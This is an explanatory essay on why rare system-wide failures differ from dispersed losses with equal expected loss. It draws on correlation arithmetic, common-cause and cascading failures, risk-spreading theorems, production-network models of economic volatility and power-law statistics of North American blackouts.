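# Why rare system-wide failures differ from losses spread across many elements

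## Dispersed losses and system-wide failures

Large systems such as power grids, banking networks and cloud computing services have many *elements*, which are single parts that can fail, for example a power line, a bank, a server or a customer's connection. Two such systems can have the same average loss from very different patterns of failure. A *dispersed loss* consists of many small failures, each confined to one or a few elements. A *system-wide failure* is one event that disables a large share of the elements at once. Suppose every customer of one electricity company goes without power for three hours a year, each at a different time, while the customers of another company all lose power together for three days once in 24 years. Customers of both companies lose an average of three hours a year. Reliability engineers, financial regulators, disaster planners and moral philosophers disagree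 about whether the two companies have done equally badly, and part of the disagreement depends on simple arithmetic.

### Two systems with the same average loss

Two hypothetical systems each have 10,000 elements, and the failure of any element is a loss of 1 unit. In system A, each element has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the elements fail independently. In system B, all the elements depend on one shared part, which has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. When that part fails, every element stops, and the loss is 10,000 units.

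The *expected loss* is the average loss, found by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. It is 100 a year for both A (10,000 × 0.01 × 1) and B (0.01 × 10,000).

The *standard deviation* measures how far the loss in a typical year is from that average. It is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. An element that fails with probability p, causing a loss of 1, has a variance of p(1 − p). The elements of A are *independent*, meaning that one failure does not change the probability of the others, and the variances of independent elements add up. So A has a variance of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 99 and a standard deviation of about 10. It loses between 70 and 130 in nearly every year. B loses 10,000 in one year out of 100 on average and nothing in the other years, so its loss is never close to 100. Its standard deviation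 is about 995.

A's steadiness comes from *dilution*, which means that random variation shrinks relative to the total as independent elements are added. With 100 elements, we would expect one failure a year in A, give or take one. With a million, we would expect 10,000, give or take 100, or 1% of the total. Adding elements to B doesn't dilute its variation, because they all depend on the same part.

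Whether rare system-wide failures and dispersed losses carry the same risk depends on how risk is defined. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, adopts expected loss as its main definition but cautions that a single value cannot show whether it comes from many small scenarios or a few large ones. The chapter also reproduces a list of eleven formal definitions from the social sciences, some of which use the worst possible consequence or the variance. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) rejected "probability times consequence" as misleading because it equates a rare, very damaging scenario with a frequent, mild one. They defined risk as a full list of scenarios, each with its probability and damage. Expected loss is one summary of that list, but they considered a single number "not a big enough concept" to convey risk.

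Kaplan and Garrick turned the list into a *risk curve*, which plots the probability that the loss exceeds each given size. A's curve stays close to 100% up to a loss of about 75 and falls almost to zero by 130. B's curve stays at 1% up to 10,000. The area under each curve equals the expected loss, which is 100 for both.

### What a little correlation does

Real systems mostly lie between A and B. *Correlation*, written r, measures how strongly two elements tend to fail in the same years: it is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. When every element has the same failure probability p and every pair the same correlation r, the number of failures among n elements has the variance

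n p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula describes system A at r = 0 and system B at r = 1. Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori (2008), in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, write the same expression as a sum of two terms. The first comes from the n individual elements, and the second from the n(n − 1) pairs, counting each pair in both orders. Ten thousand elements form almost 100 million such pairs, so even a tiny correlation per pair can make the second term much larger than the first.

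Even a correlation as small as r = 0.01 raises system A's variance from 99 to about 10,000, and its standard deviation from about 10 to about 100, without changing the expected loss. At that correlation, once one element has failed, the chance that any other given element fails in the same year is about 2% instead of 1%.

The figure is realistic. *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts* (Mori, 2026) analysed yearly defaults among companies rated by Moody's between 1920 and 2023. There were 2,573 rated companies in the average year. About 1.6% of companies defaulted per year, with a correlation of 0.011 between pairs. A pool of that size would have about 40 expected defaults, with a standard deviation of roughly 35 at the measured correlation, compared with roughly 6 if defaults were independent.

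Correlation also limits dilution. *Asset correlation estimation for inhomogeneous exposure pools* (2017), a work on loan portfolios, splits the variance of the failure rate into two parts: p(1 − p)(1 − r)/n, which shrinks as the pool grows, and p(1 − p)r, which does not. Here p is each element's probability of failure, r is the correlation between failures, and n is the number of elements. With p and r both at 0.01, the standard deviation of the failure rate cannot fall below about one percentage point, which is as large as the expected rate itself. The failure rate of a million elements would therefore vary almost as much as that of 10,000.

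However, systems with the same correlation can face quite different dangers. System A could have a correlation of about 0.01 in either of two ways. In the first, the failure probability varies around 1% from year to year, so the elements share good and bad years. The figures below assume that this probability follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for a quantity between 0 and 1. In the second, 1% of each element's failures come from a rare fault that takes out all 10,000 elements at once, and the other failures are independent.

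| System | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Chance per year of losing more than 300 | Chance per year of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, independent | 100 | about 10 | practically zero | practically zero |
| A, shared good and bad years | 100 | about 100 | about 1 in 20 | practically zero |
| A, rare fault that hits all | 100 | about 100 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
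| B | 100 | about 995 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

The two middle rows have the same mean and standard deviation but otherwise differ greatly. Shared good and bad years make both very low and very high losses more likely, an effect that *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) illustrates for loans. About one year in ten would have fewer than ten failures, which would almost never happen if the elements were independent. Extreme losses depend on how the shared factor behaves at its own extremes, a result that *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022) cites for models of this type. Knowing p and r is therefore not enough to determine how likely a system-wide failure is.

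### Three routes to a system-wide failure

Independent failures practically never add up to a collapse in a system as large as A. A collapse requires something that links the elements, and it can link them in three ways.

Several elements can fail together because they share a design, a supplier, a maintenance routine or exposure to a hazard such as a flood. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines common-cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". They matter most where safety depends on spares. Suppose a plant needs only one of three pumps, and each pump fails with a probability of 1%. If the pumps fail independently, the probability of losing all three is one in a million. If instead 1% of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables all three, that probability rises to about one in 10,000, roughly a hundred times higher, although each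 pump is as reliable as before.

This calculation uses the "beta factor", the simplest of the common-cause models in *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The model covers failures of one component or of the whole group, and ignores failures of any number in between. Buying different kinds of pump helps less than one might expect, because they can share parts. The handbook records a 1998 event at the Sequoyah plant in which motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps both failed through their packing, which was common to both types. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) raise the possibility that institutions relying on shared AI models could also fail together.

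In a **cascade**, one element's failure makes others fail, and those cause further failures. Dobson, in *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures*, calls this the main way in which an accident of limited scope becomes a widespread failure, with each failure weakening the system and making the next more likely. The *propagation rate* is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues (2016), in *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures*, apply "cascading" to a disruption that passes from one infrastructure to another, such as from telecommunications to banking. But power engineers reserve the term for a sequence of component failures that progressively weakens a power system, a definition that appears in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018).

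**One element on which everything depends.** System B is the pure case. Lewis and Petit's *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis* describes an everyday example, an electricity substation that supplies both homes and the water utility's pumping stations. Reliability analysts often count this as a common cause too, and the distinction is slight. In practice, the two differ in how they are repaired. Each pump needs repair after a common-cause failure, but when the substation fails, the homes and pumps it supplies are intact, and repairing the substation restores service to all of them.

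Actual events can combine a common cause with failures that spread through dependence. Stergiopoulos and colleagues recount a 2004 case in which a broken pipe flooded a telecommunications node in Rome. The water knocked out the main power supply, kept the backup generators from starting and damaged the batteries, so a common cause disabled the node's backups along with its main supply. Many other elements depended on the node. Check-in at Fiumicino airport closed, banks and post offices had delays, and the local power distributor could no longer monitor its network remotely.

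Loss records alone may not show whether losses spread or had a common cause. Mori used default counts to try to distinguish contagion between companies from bad years that hit all companies together. Changing conditions explained most of the variation in defaults. For the whole pool, the fit clearly improved when the model included contagion in which each initial default can spread to others, but not when it included a form in which a single infectious default starts contagion for every company. The choice of model affects the estimates for the worst years. For a pool of constant size, the worst 1% of years averaged 180 defaults in the record, 221 in the model with changing conditions alone, and 170 in the model that added contagion.

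### Rarity and size are different properties

System-wide failures are often rare, but the definition doesn't require them to be. If the shared part in system B failed every other year, each failure would still be system-wide. The failure of a single element of A would be trivial even if it had only a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Anyone who calls something a *high-impact, low-probability event* therefore has to show both that one event disables a large share of the system and that such events seldom happen.

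The phrase "high impact, low probability" has no settled meaning. Pescaroli, McMillan and colleagues (2025), in *Definitions and taxonomy for High Impact Low Probability (HILP) and outlier events*, compared official definitions and called the field "fragmented". A European Commission research call describes low-probability events as hard to anticipate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change includes events whose probability is "not well known". A 2011 text from the US infrastructure security agency refers to events too improbable to meet private companies' threshold for action. These definitions describe surprise, ignorance and neglect, which differ from one another and from a small probability.

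National risk registers use different numerical thresholds for likelihood and impact. System B's shared part has a 4.9% chance of failing at least once in five years. By the cut-offs that Pescaroli and colleagues collected, this falls just inside the British range for a "remote" chance (up to 5% over five years) and the Dutch range for "unlikely" (0.05% to 5%). It would be too high to count as "low" in Sweden's 2012 assessment, where a "low" likelihood must be less than once in 500 years. Finland's register gives no likelihoods. The thresholds for impact differ even more. The highest category starts at 50 deaths in Sweden, above 1,000 in Britain and above 10,000 in the Netherlands.

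Planners had regarded a pandemic as a high-probability event before 2020, and some risk registers listed it, so it was doubtful that COVID-19 counted as "low-probability". Pescaroli and colleagues kept it among their examples anyway because, they argued, its cascading effects set it apart.

They interviewed 38 senior practitioners and then proposed two definitions of their own, a long one for researchers and a short one for practitioners. Both include uncertainty and surprise, and the long one makes the label depend on context. The interviewees agreed that a fixed threshold such as 1,000 casualties should be dropped. As a guide, the team suggests a probability of less than 2.5% over five years, which would exclude system B. These definitions may well suit emergency planners, who have to prepare for events nobody has thought through, but they are less suited to comparing risks, because a rare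 collapse that was fully understood would hardly qualify, however much it destroyed.

### Heavy tails and the four views

Unlike in B, losses in real systems rarely come in just two sizes. A distribution of losses has a *heavy tail* when the probability of exceeding a given size falls only slowly at large sizes. The *tail exponent* measures how fast this probability falls, and a lower exponent means a heavier tail.

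There are four competing views on how to compare dispersed losses with system-wide failures. The first is that expected loss is enough to judge both, so A and B are equally bad. The second is that rare large failures cause most of the loss in many real systems, so little of it shows up in ordinary years. The third is that a system's structure, meaning what depends on what, determines which kind of loss it suffers. The fourth is a value judgment that a concentrated catastrophe is worse in itself than the same expected harm spread out, a preference known as *catastrophe aversion*.

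## The case for judging both by expected loss

Systems A and B both lose 100 a year on average, but B's losses vary a hundred times as much. People who judge the two equally bad argue that this variation stops mattering when somebody holds many separate risks, or when many people share a single risk, so only the averages need comparing. Insurers, macroeconomists and public-finance economists rely on different versions of this argument, and each version has conditions that a system with shared parts may not meet.

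### Pooling separate risks

Insurance works because of the *law of large numbers*. As the number of independent losses with the same finite expected value grows, their average almost certainly comes close to that value. Suppose each customer has a 1% chance a year of losing 1 unit. Someone uninsured would have to set aside the whole unit to be safe. An insurer holding its expected claims plus three standard deviations needs about 0.04 units per customer with 100 customers, 0.013 with 10,000, and 0.0103 with a million. The safety margin per customer almost disappears, and the cost of cover approaches the expected loss of 0.01.

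Concentrated losses can be pooled too. An insurer that covered only system B would need 10,000 units in reserve, compared with about 130 for system A. If it covered 10,000 systems like B, each with its own shared part, about 100 would fail in a typical year, give or take 10. The insurer would then need about 1.3 million units in reserve, or 130 per system. Similarly, for an insurer that covers thousands of towns, a blackout across one whole town is a single failure among many possible ones.

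Averaging B's loss over more years steadies it, just as adding systems does, but very slowly. The average would take 10,000 years to become as steady as A's loss in a single year.

Pooling works fully only if the losses are independent, since even a slight correlation limits how much it can reduce the risk. An insurer whose customers all use the same cloud provider therefore holds something closer to one copy of system B than to 10,000 separate risks. Pooling also requires that the expected loss be finite and that no single policy make up a large part of the total. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n only if the variance is finite too.

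### Lucas's argument about whole economies

Macroeconomists have applied the same reasoning to national output. They call an unexpected change in the productivity of a firm or sector a *shock*, and they measure *volatility* by the standard deviation of output or its growth. If shocks to different producers are independent, positive shocks to some tend to offset negative shocks to others. The more finely one divides the economy, the more completely the shocks cancel out. *From Micro to Macro via Production Networks* (Carvalho, 2014) traces this argument back at least to Robert Lucas in 1977.

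Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, gives the arithmetic for an economy of firms that don't trade with each other. If every firm has volatility σ and the firms' shares of output are s₁, s₂ and so on, total output has the volatility

σ × √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

With n firms of equal size, each share is 1/n and the expression becomes σ/√n. Gabaix puts σ, the volatility of a large firm, at 12% a year. A million equal firms would give the economy a volatility of 0.012%, while actual economies fluctuate by around 1%. Many economists concluded that booms and recessions must come from shocks that hit all producers at once.

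Lucas's argument therefore allows for system-wide losses, but not ones that start as separate problems in individual firms. It assumes that shocks are independent, that no firm or sector keeps a large share of output as n grows, and that trade between producers doesn't give a few of them an outsized effect on the rest.

### Spreading one risk over many people

Pooling needs many risks, but in 1970 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind published an argument that works for just one. They argued that when a government spreads the result of a risky project across a large number of taxpayers, the total cost of bearing the risk becomes insignificant, and the government should judge the project by its expected value. Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, quotes their explanation that the "risk-spreading aspect" matters, rather than the government's ability to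 pool its investments.

The argument depends on how the *risk premium* behaves, which is the amount a person would pay to replace an uncertain sum with its average. For small risks the premium is roughly proportional to the variance. A person who takes on 1/n of a project takes on only 1/n² of its variance. *Risk Sharing Markets* accordingly gives each taxpayer's premium as

aσ² / 2n²

where σ² is the variance of the whole project and a measures the taxpayer's dislike of risk. Adding up n such premiums gives aσ²/2n, so doubling the number of taxpayers halves the total cost of the risk. Gallagher and Snow, in *Evaluating Uncertain Public Projects*, regard the fall in the total as the decisive step. Each person's share of any burden gets smaller as more people carry it, but normally the total stays the same.

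If one unit of loss is €1,000, the failure of system B costs €10 million. Spread over 10 million taxpayers, that is €1 each. Hardly anyone would pay more than the expected loss of one cent to avoid a 1% chance of losing €1. A government in this position could treat A and B alike.

The conditions are demanding, though. Foldes and Rees listed them in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977). The government must collect all the benefits and pay all the costs before passing on the net result through taxes. The project's returns must be independent of what people would earn without it. And each person's share must shrink towards zero as the population grows.

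Infrastructure is one of Foldes and Rees's main examples of where the Arrow-Lind theorem fails. Its returns rise and fall with national income, so losses tend to come when taxpayers are already worse off. A national electricity grid has to grow with the population, so each person's share of the risk doesn't shrink. Some losses also fall on small groups, a problem Arrow and Lind avoided by assuming that the government compensates every loser, which they admitted was unrealistic. Even the tax system can undo the independence the theorem needs, because the project's revenue changes tax rates or public spending, which affect everybody's income. Foldes and Rees concluded that the theorem applies only in "extremely restricted" circumstances.

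More recently, *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem* restated the central condition that the benefits must be independent of the risk facing the whole economy. It attributes part of the public sector's growth in several Western countries to a misreading of the theorem, which made risky projects look better than they were.

A failure of system B that shut down a country's industry would violate the condition about incomes, because wages would fall just as people had to pay for the losses. Some harms also can't be shared. A death can't be divided among millions of people, so comparing disasters by expected deaths requires a different justification, such as the moral principle that every life counts equally.

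### When a few firms are very large

Gabaix tested the assumption that no firm is too large and found that it fails badly. US firm sizes approximately follow *Zipf's law*, which means the number of firms above a given size is inversely proportional to that size, so about a tenth as many firms have more than 10,000 employees as have more than 1,000. The distribution has a heavy tail with an exponent of about 1. The economist Robert Axtell estimated it at 1.06 from census data.

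Under Zipf's law, volatility falls in proportion to 1/ln N, where N is the number of firms and ln is the natural logarithm. In Gabaix's rough calculation, if the smallest firm has size 1, the largest of N firms typically has size of about N, and all the firms together total about N ln N. The largest firm's share is therefore about 1/ln N, large enough for its troubles to noticeably affect the total. Going from 10,000 firms to a million would cut volatility by 90% if the firms were equal, but only by about a third under Zipf's law. In his simulations of a million firms, each with a volatility of 12%, the economy's volatility was typically 1.4%, more than a hundred times the figure for equal firms.

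Volatility falls at the full 1/√N rate when the tail exponent ζ is above 2, because firm sizes then have a finite variance. When ζ is between 1 and 2, volatility falls more slowly, as 1/N^(1 − 1/ζ).

A very large firm pools many shops or factories, but they share some risks. Gabaix points out that when Walmart buys supermarkets, they become exposed to Walmart's own shocks, such as a bad decision at headquarters. If a firm's parts were independent, doubling its size would reduce its volatility by 29%. Among companies listed on the US stock market, the reduction is about 11%, and he suspects it would be smaller still if the data included unlisted firms.

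He then looked for the effect in US data from 1951 to 2008. For each year he took the 100 largest firms outside oil, energy and finance, and measured how far each firm's growth in sales per employee differed from the group average. He weighted these differences by the firms' sales relative to national output and added them up. This sum, together with its values for the two previous years, explained about 35% of the variation in growth in output per person. When he compared each firm with others in its own industry, the figure was 48%.

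His clearest example is the strike that stopped work at General Motors for ten weeks in 1970. The company's sales had equalled 2.5% of national output the year before, and its sales per employee fell about 20% relative to its industry. This lowered national output by roughly 0.5%, in a year when growth was three percentage points below average. If knock-on effects tripled the damage, as his regressions suggest, the strike accounted for about half of the shortfall.

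The evidence is weakest on causation. A large firm may do badly because it is unusually sensitive to a recession that began elsewhere, and subtracting the average growth of other firms only partly removes this effect. Gabaix calls his results provisional for this reason. The finding about dilution depends much less on the regressions, since it follows from firm sizes and the assumption that volatility hardly falls with size.

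### When many producers depend on one supplier

A firm or sector doesn't have to be a giant in the eyes of consumers to affect the whole economy. It can also be a supplier that many others need. Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues (2012), in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, worked out what this does to Lucas's argument. They gave each of n sectors an *influence*, which is the percentage change in total output when that sector's productivity changes by 1%. The influence vᵢ of sector i is

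vᵢ = α/n + (1 − α) × (w₁ᵢv₁ + w₂ᵢv₂ + … + wₙᵢvₙ)

Here α is the share of labour in production, and wⱼᵢ is the share of sector j's purchased inputs that comes from sector i. The first term is the sector's direct contribution to what households consume. The second adds part of the influence of each of its customers. Each customer's influence includes part of the influence of its own customers, so the formula covers the whole supply chain. The sectors' influences add up to 1, and volatility has the same form as before, with influences in place of shares of output.

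In a symmetric network, every sector has an influence of 1/n and volatility falls as 1/√n, whether the sectors buy nothing from each other or each buys the same amount from all of them. In a *star network*, one sector supplies all the inputs that the others use. The formula gives this hub an influence of about 1 − α, however many sectors there are. Purchased inputs make up about 55% of production in the US data, so volatility in a star with that share could never fall below 55% of a single sector's volatility. Carvalho compares such a hub to a major airport, whose closure disrupts flights all over a country.

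Counting a supplier's direct customers can be misleading. Acemoglu and colleagues describe two economies whose sectors have the same numbers of direct customers. In one, the major suppliers all depend on a single supplier further up the chain, and volatility never dies out as the number of sectors, n, grows. In the other, the major suppliers don't all depend on one supplier, and volatility can fall as fast as 1/n^(1/4), so 10,000 sectors would divide it by about 10. The US car industry was close to the first case in 2008. The head of Ford asked the Senate to rescue his rivals, General Motors and Chrysler, because the three companies used largely the same parts suppliers and Ford's plants might have stopped within days if its rivals failed.

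Acemoglu and colleagues estimated where the US economy lies between these extremes, using official tables from 1972 to 2002 that show what each of 417 to 529 industries bought from the others. They measured how important each industry was as a supplier to other suppliers. Among the top fifth of industries, this measure had a heavy tail, with an average exponent of 1.18. By their theorem, aggregate volatility then falls more slowly than 1/n^0.15 as the number of sectors, n, grows. With 10,000 sectors, aggregate volatility would be 100 times smaller than that of a single sector under Lucas's argument, but at most about 4 times smaller under this estimate.

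| Structure | How fast volatility falls | Divisor for 10,000 elements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal and independent, or a symmetric network | √n | 100 |
| Firm sizes that follow Zipf's law | ln n | about 9 |
| US supply links, as estimated | slower than n^0.15 | at most about 4 |
| Star, with inputs at 55% of production | does not fall towards zero | about 1.8 |

The divisors for Zipf's law and the US come from the growth rates alone, so they are only rough guides. The US estimate also extrapolates from about 500 industries to many thousands, which Acemoglu and colleagues describe as speculative. But their data allow a check without extrapolation. In the 1972 data, going from a table of 84 industries to one of 483 should have reduced the effect of separate shocks by 58% if the shocks averaged out in the ordinary way. The actual reduction was 29%.

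The same work also gives the strongest support for relying on dilution. Volatility falls as 1/√n in any *balanced* network, where no sector becomes an ever larger supplier to the rest as n grows, provided that purchased inputs aren't too large a part of production. The number of links makes no difference. When n is 10,000, volatility falls by a factor of 100 both in a complete network, where each sector has thousands of suppliers, and in a ring, where each has only one and a break anywhere might seem enough to stop everything. Shocks can therefore still average out when sectors depend on one another, but not when they depend on the same few suppliers.

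This holds for systems in which the effects passed along the links are proportional to the shock, so a shock half as large does half the harm to each customer. Customers that cope with small shocks but fail completely at some threshold, such as banks, don't behave this way. Earlier work by Allen and Gale found that banks linked in a ring were more prone to collapse than banks that were all linked to one another.

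### Equal volatility, unequal risk of a deep downturn

Economies with the same volatility can face very different dangers, as the two correlated versions of system A did. *Microeconomic Origins of Macroeconomic Tail Risks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2017) shows that volatility depends on the combined influence of all sectors. The risk of an extreme fall depends on how large the most influential sector's share of that influence is, and on how often individual sectors suffer extreme shocks.

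Suppose one economy consists of 100 equal sectors. In another, one sector produces 10% of output and 10,000 tiny sectors produce the rest. If all sectors are equally volatile and independent, both economies have about a tenth of the volatility of a single sector. But for output to fall by five standard deviations, many sectors have to do badly in the same year in the first economy, while a very bad year for the big sector is enough in the second.

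How much this matters depends on how the shocks are distributed. If they follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, the chance of such a fall is about one in 3.5 million a year in both economies. No network can make extreme falls more common than the bell curve implies if every sector's shocks are normal. But if the shocks have *exponential tails*, so that each further step in size makes a shock rarer by the same factor, the chance is about one in 1.9 million in the first economy and one in 2,400 in the second.

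Real shocks seem to have tails closer to exponential than to normal. Acemoglu and colleagues examined productivity in 459 US manufacturing industries and fitted a parameter that is 1 for exponential tails and 2 for normal ones. The median was 1.25.

In their theory, an economy can also look ordinary most of the time. Even a supplier to a tiny fraction of all sectors can make extreme falls more likely while everyday fluctuations still follow a normal distribution. US output since 1947 fits this pattern. A normal distribution describes most quarters well but underestimates the number of large downturns. Volatility can even decline while the risk of a deep fall increases, if the largest sector stays as it is and the others become more evenly balanced. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest this as one way to interpret the decades of unusually calm growth before the severe recession of 2007–2009.

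One simulation of the economy used exponential shocks and the actual sizes of US sectors in 2007. Its output departed from the bell curve at around two standard deviations from the average, but not when all the sectors were made equal. The simulation did less well at reproducing how widely recessions spread. In 1973 and 2008, the two years when US output fell by two standard deviations, more than 10% of manufacturing industries had falls just as extreme for them. When total output fell that far in the simulation, the chance of such widespread declines was only 0.17%, and without supply links it was practically zero. This gap suggests that actual recessions also involve common causes, or ways of spreading that the model leaves out.

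Other tests have mostly concerned volatility. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study of all French firms by di Giovanni, Levchenko and Mejean, which found that shocks to individual firms contribute significantly to national fluctuations. They also cite two studies from 2015 and 2016 that observed shocks passing along supply links. This evidence makes it hard to argue that separate shocks always average out. It is less certain that dominant sectors cause deep downturns, because the case still depends largely on theory and simulation.

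### Counting the system-wide event in full

Defenders of expected loss can accept all of this. In the network models, shocks average zero, so a star and a ring have the same average log output. The structure affects how far output varies from that average. Defenders can therefore no longer assume that ordinary years are representative. When they calculate expected loss, they have to include the system-wide event with its own probability and its full loss.

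When many elements fail together, the total loss can be far more than the sum of the losses from separate failures. If one home loses power, the neighbours can help and a repair crew is available, but if 10,000 homes lose power together, food spoils everywhere, pumps stop and the crews can't keep up. Suppose each outage in a mass blackout causes a loss of 3 units instead of 1. System B's expected loss then rises to 300 a year while A's stays at 100, so B comes out worse without any special rule for catastrophes. Similarly, if a deep recession does more harm per euro of lost output than a mild one, the economy with the dominant sector has the higher expected harm, even though the two economies have the same average output and volatility.

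The calculation should also include the cost of keeping enough money available to pay for losses. An insurer that covers B alone must keep 10,000 units available. If holding that money costs 5% a year, the insurer pays 500 units a year, five times the original expected loss. For A, it pays about 6 or 7 units a year. The difference almost disappears if the insurer can pool B with thousands of unrelated systems, but there may be only one national grid, with no others to pool it with.

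I think the strongest version of the view is that once every consequence is in the sum, anyone who still prefers A to B when their totals are equal needs a further reason. But this approach depends heavily on an accurate estimate. If the shared part's chance of failing is 3% instead of 1%, B's expected loss triples. An analyst who overlooks the shared part will put the expected loss at zero, and B's actual losses will match that estimate in 99 years out of 100.

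## The case that rare large failures carry most of the loss

Analysts can divide the expected loss among small, medium and large failures to see which size contributes most. Several blackout researchers argue that a few large blackouts account for more of the expected loss than all the others combined.

### How a power law divides the loss

The argument starts from how quickly failures become rarer as they get larger. Under a *power law*, the probability that a failure exceeds size s is

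P(size > s) = (s/s₀)^(−a)

for all sizes above some minimum s₀. Here a is the tail exponent. If a = 1, failures above ten times a given size are ten times rarer.

Suppose also that the loss from a failure grows as s^g. If g = 1, loss is proportional to size, and if g is higher, large failures cause more loss per unit of size. Multiplying loss by probability and summing over sizes from s to 10s gives an expected loss proportional to s^(g−a). Each tenfold step in size therefore contributes 10^(g−a) times as much as the step before it. Large failures account for most of the expected loss if g is greater than a, and small ones do if g is less than a.

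With a = 1 and g = 1.5, each step contributes about 3.2 times as much as the last. The table shows this for 1,000 blackouts, with size measured in megawatts (MW) of lost supply. It also shows an exponential tail with the same share of blackouts, one tenth, above 1,000 MW.

| Size of blackout | Number, power law | Share of cost if g = 1 | Share of cost if g = 1.5 | Number, exponential tail | Share of cost if g = 1.5 |
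|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–1,000 MW | 900 | 33% | 7% | 900 | 59% |
| 1,000–10,000 MW | 90 | 33% | 22% | 100 | 41% |
| 10,000–100,000 MW | 9 | 33% | 71% | practically none | practically none |

The power-law columns leave out the largest one in 1,000 blackouts. In the exponential case, every additional 900 MW makes a blackout ten times rarer, so only one in 100 billion would exceed 10,000 MW. Costs can't grow fast enough with blackout size to offset that drop in frequency.

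Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) explained in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series* that if power lines failed independently, the number lost at once would have an exponential tail, and the risk of large blackouts would be negligible. In a simulated grid where failures could spread, the number followed a power law instead. Their records of 427 North American blackouts between 1984 and 1998 had a similar tail, which hardly changed when they left out the half related to weather.

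### When the average depends on the largest event

If a is above 1, the mean size of a failure is a × s₀/(a − 1). The mean is 11 times the minimum size, s₀, when a = 1.1 and 101 times when a = 1.01. If a is 1 or below, the mean is infinite.

Any actual set of records has a finite average, even when the theoretical mean is infinite. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that the average then varies enormously from one set of records to the next, because a set occasionally includes a huge event. The largest of n events grows roughly as n^(1/a). At a = 1, a record with ten times as many events typically has a largest event ten times as big, so collecting more data steadies the average far more slowly than it does for system A.

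Newman also shows that when a is above 1, the largest fraction P of events makes up P^(1 − 1/a) of the total. The top 1% make up 10% of the total at a = 2, 46% at a = 1.2 and 66% at a = 1.1. The same formulas work for costs if a is replaced by a/g. Blackouts with a = 1.2 have a finite mean size, but if g = 1.5 their costs have a tail exponent of 0.8, so the expected cost is infinite.

The mean loss can't actually be infinite, because no grid can lose more power than it supplies. The power law has to stop at the largest possible failure, and the mean depends on where that is. If the largest possible failure is 10,000 times the smallest instead of 1,000 times, the mean rises by a third at a = 1 and nearly doubles at a = 0.75. The expected loss therefore depends largely on the worst failure the system could have, which may never have happened.

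### North American blackouts from 1984 to 2006

The most detailed estimate of how much small and large blackouts each contribute to total risk comes from *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016). The study used 22 years of reports collected by NERC, the organisation responsible for the reliability of the North American grid. Utilities had to report a blackout if, for example, it cut off 300 MW for more than 15 minutes or 50,000 customers for an hour. The study analysed the continent's two largest grids, the Eastern and Western interconnections, separately.

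In the West, the power lost in blackouts followed a power law above about 260 MW, with an exponent of 0.98 ± 0.10. To test how reliable an average is, the team took the 111 Western blackouts of at least 100 MW, about five a year, and drew 200,000 simulated blackouts from the observed distribution, equivalent to 40,000 years of operation. The mean was about 1,500 MW and the standard deviation about 4,500 MW.

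In the simulation, the average size of a single year's blackouts came within 500 MW of the true mean only 15% of the time. In two years out of three it was below 1,000 MW, so a typical year made blackouts look considerably smaller than the true average. Ten-year averages came within 500 MW only slightly more than half the time. Even after 50 years, the average would have a standard deviation of about 280 MW. The real uncertainty may be greater, because the simulation gave very little probability to blackouts larger than any on record.

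The team then compared the risk from medium blackouts (100 to 1,000 MW) with the risk from large ones (above 1,000 MW). 1,000 MW is enough for about 300,000 customers at the average US rate used by Hines, Apt and Talukdar in *Large Blackouts in North America*. Risk means probability times cost, and the team assumed that cost is proportional to the energy customers didn't receive, which depends on both how much power is lost and how long the blackout lasts. In the records, the duration of large blackouts seemed to grow at least as fast as the square root of their size, which makes g = 1.5.

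| Growth of cost with size (g) | Largest blackout in the data | Risk from medium blackouts | Risk from large blackouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30,390 MW (actual) | 60 | 700 |
| 1.0 | 30,390 MW (actual) | 3 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 150,000 MW (hypothetical) | 60 | 3,300 |
| 1.0 | 150,000 MW (hypothetical) | 3 | 16 |

The units are arbitrary, so only the comparison within each row matters. Large blackouts made up 26% of blackouts above 100 MW but accounted for 92% of the risk in the first row and 73% in the second. A pure power law with an exponent of 1 that stopped at 30,390 MW would also put most of the risk in large blackouts, though at lower ratios of about 7 to 1 and 1.5 to 1.

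The last two rows add a hypothetical collapse of the whole Western grid to the data. Because the record covers 22 years, this amounts to assuming that such a collapse happens every couple of decades. These rows show how sensitive the estimate is to one event and are not forecasts.

Carreras and colleagues advise against using the mean blackout size. They also advise against *expected shortfall*, or conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst x% of cases, because it averages the events that vary most. They would rather publish the whole curve of sizes and probabilities, or simple counts, such as one Western blackout above 10,000 MW every 11 years on average. They also want records to include every event, since many reliability statistics leave out the largest ones to keep the annual figures stable.

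This advice also gives reason to doubt their own risk table. The ratio of 700 to 60 compares two expected costs, and the larger one depends on a handful of blackouts. They call the estimates rough and consider only the direction of the difference robust.

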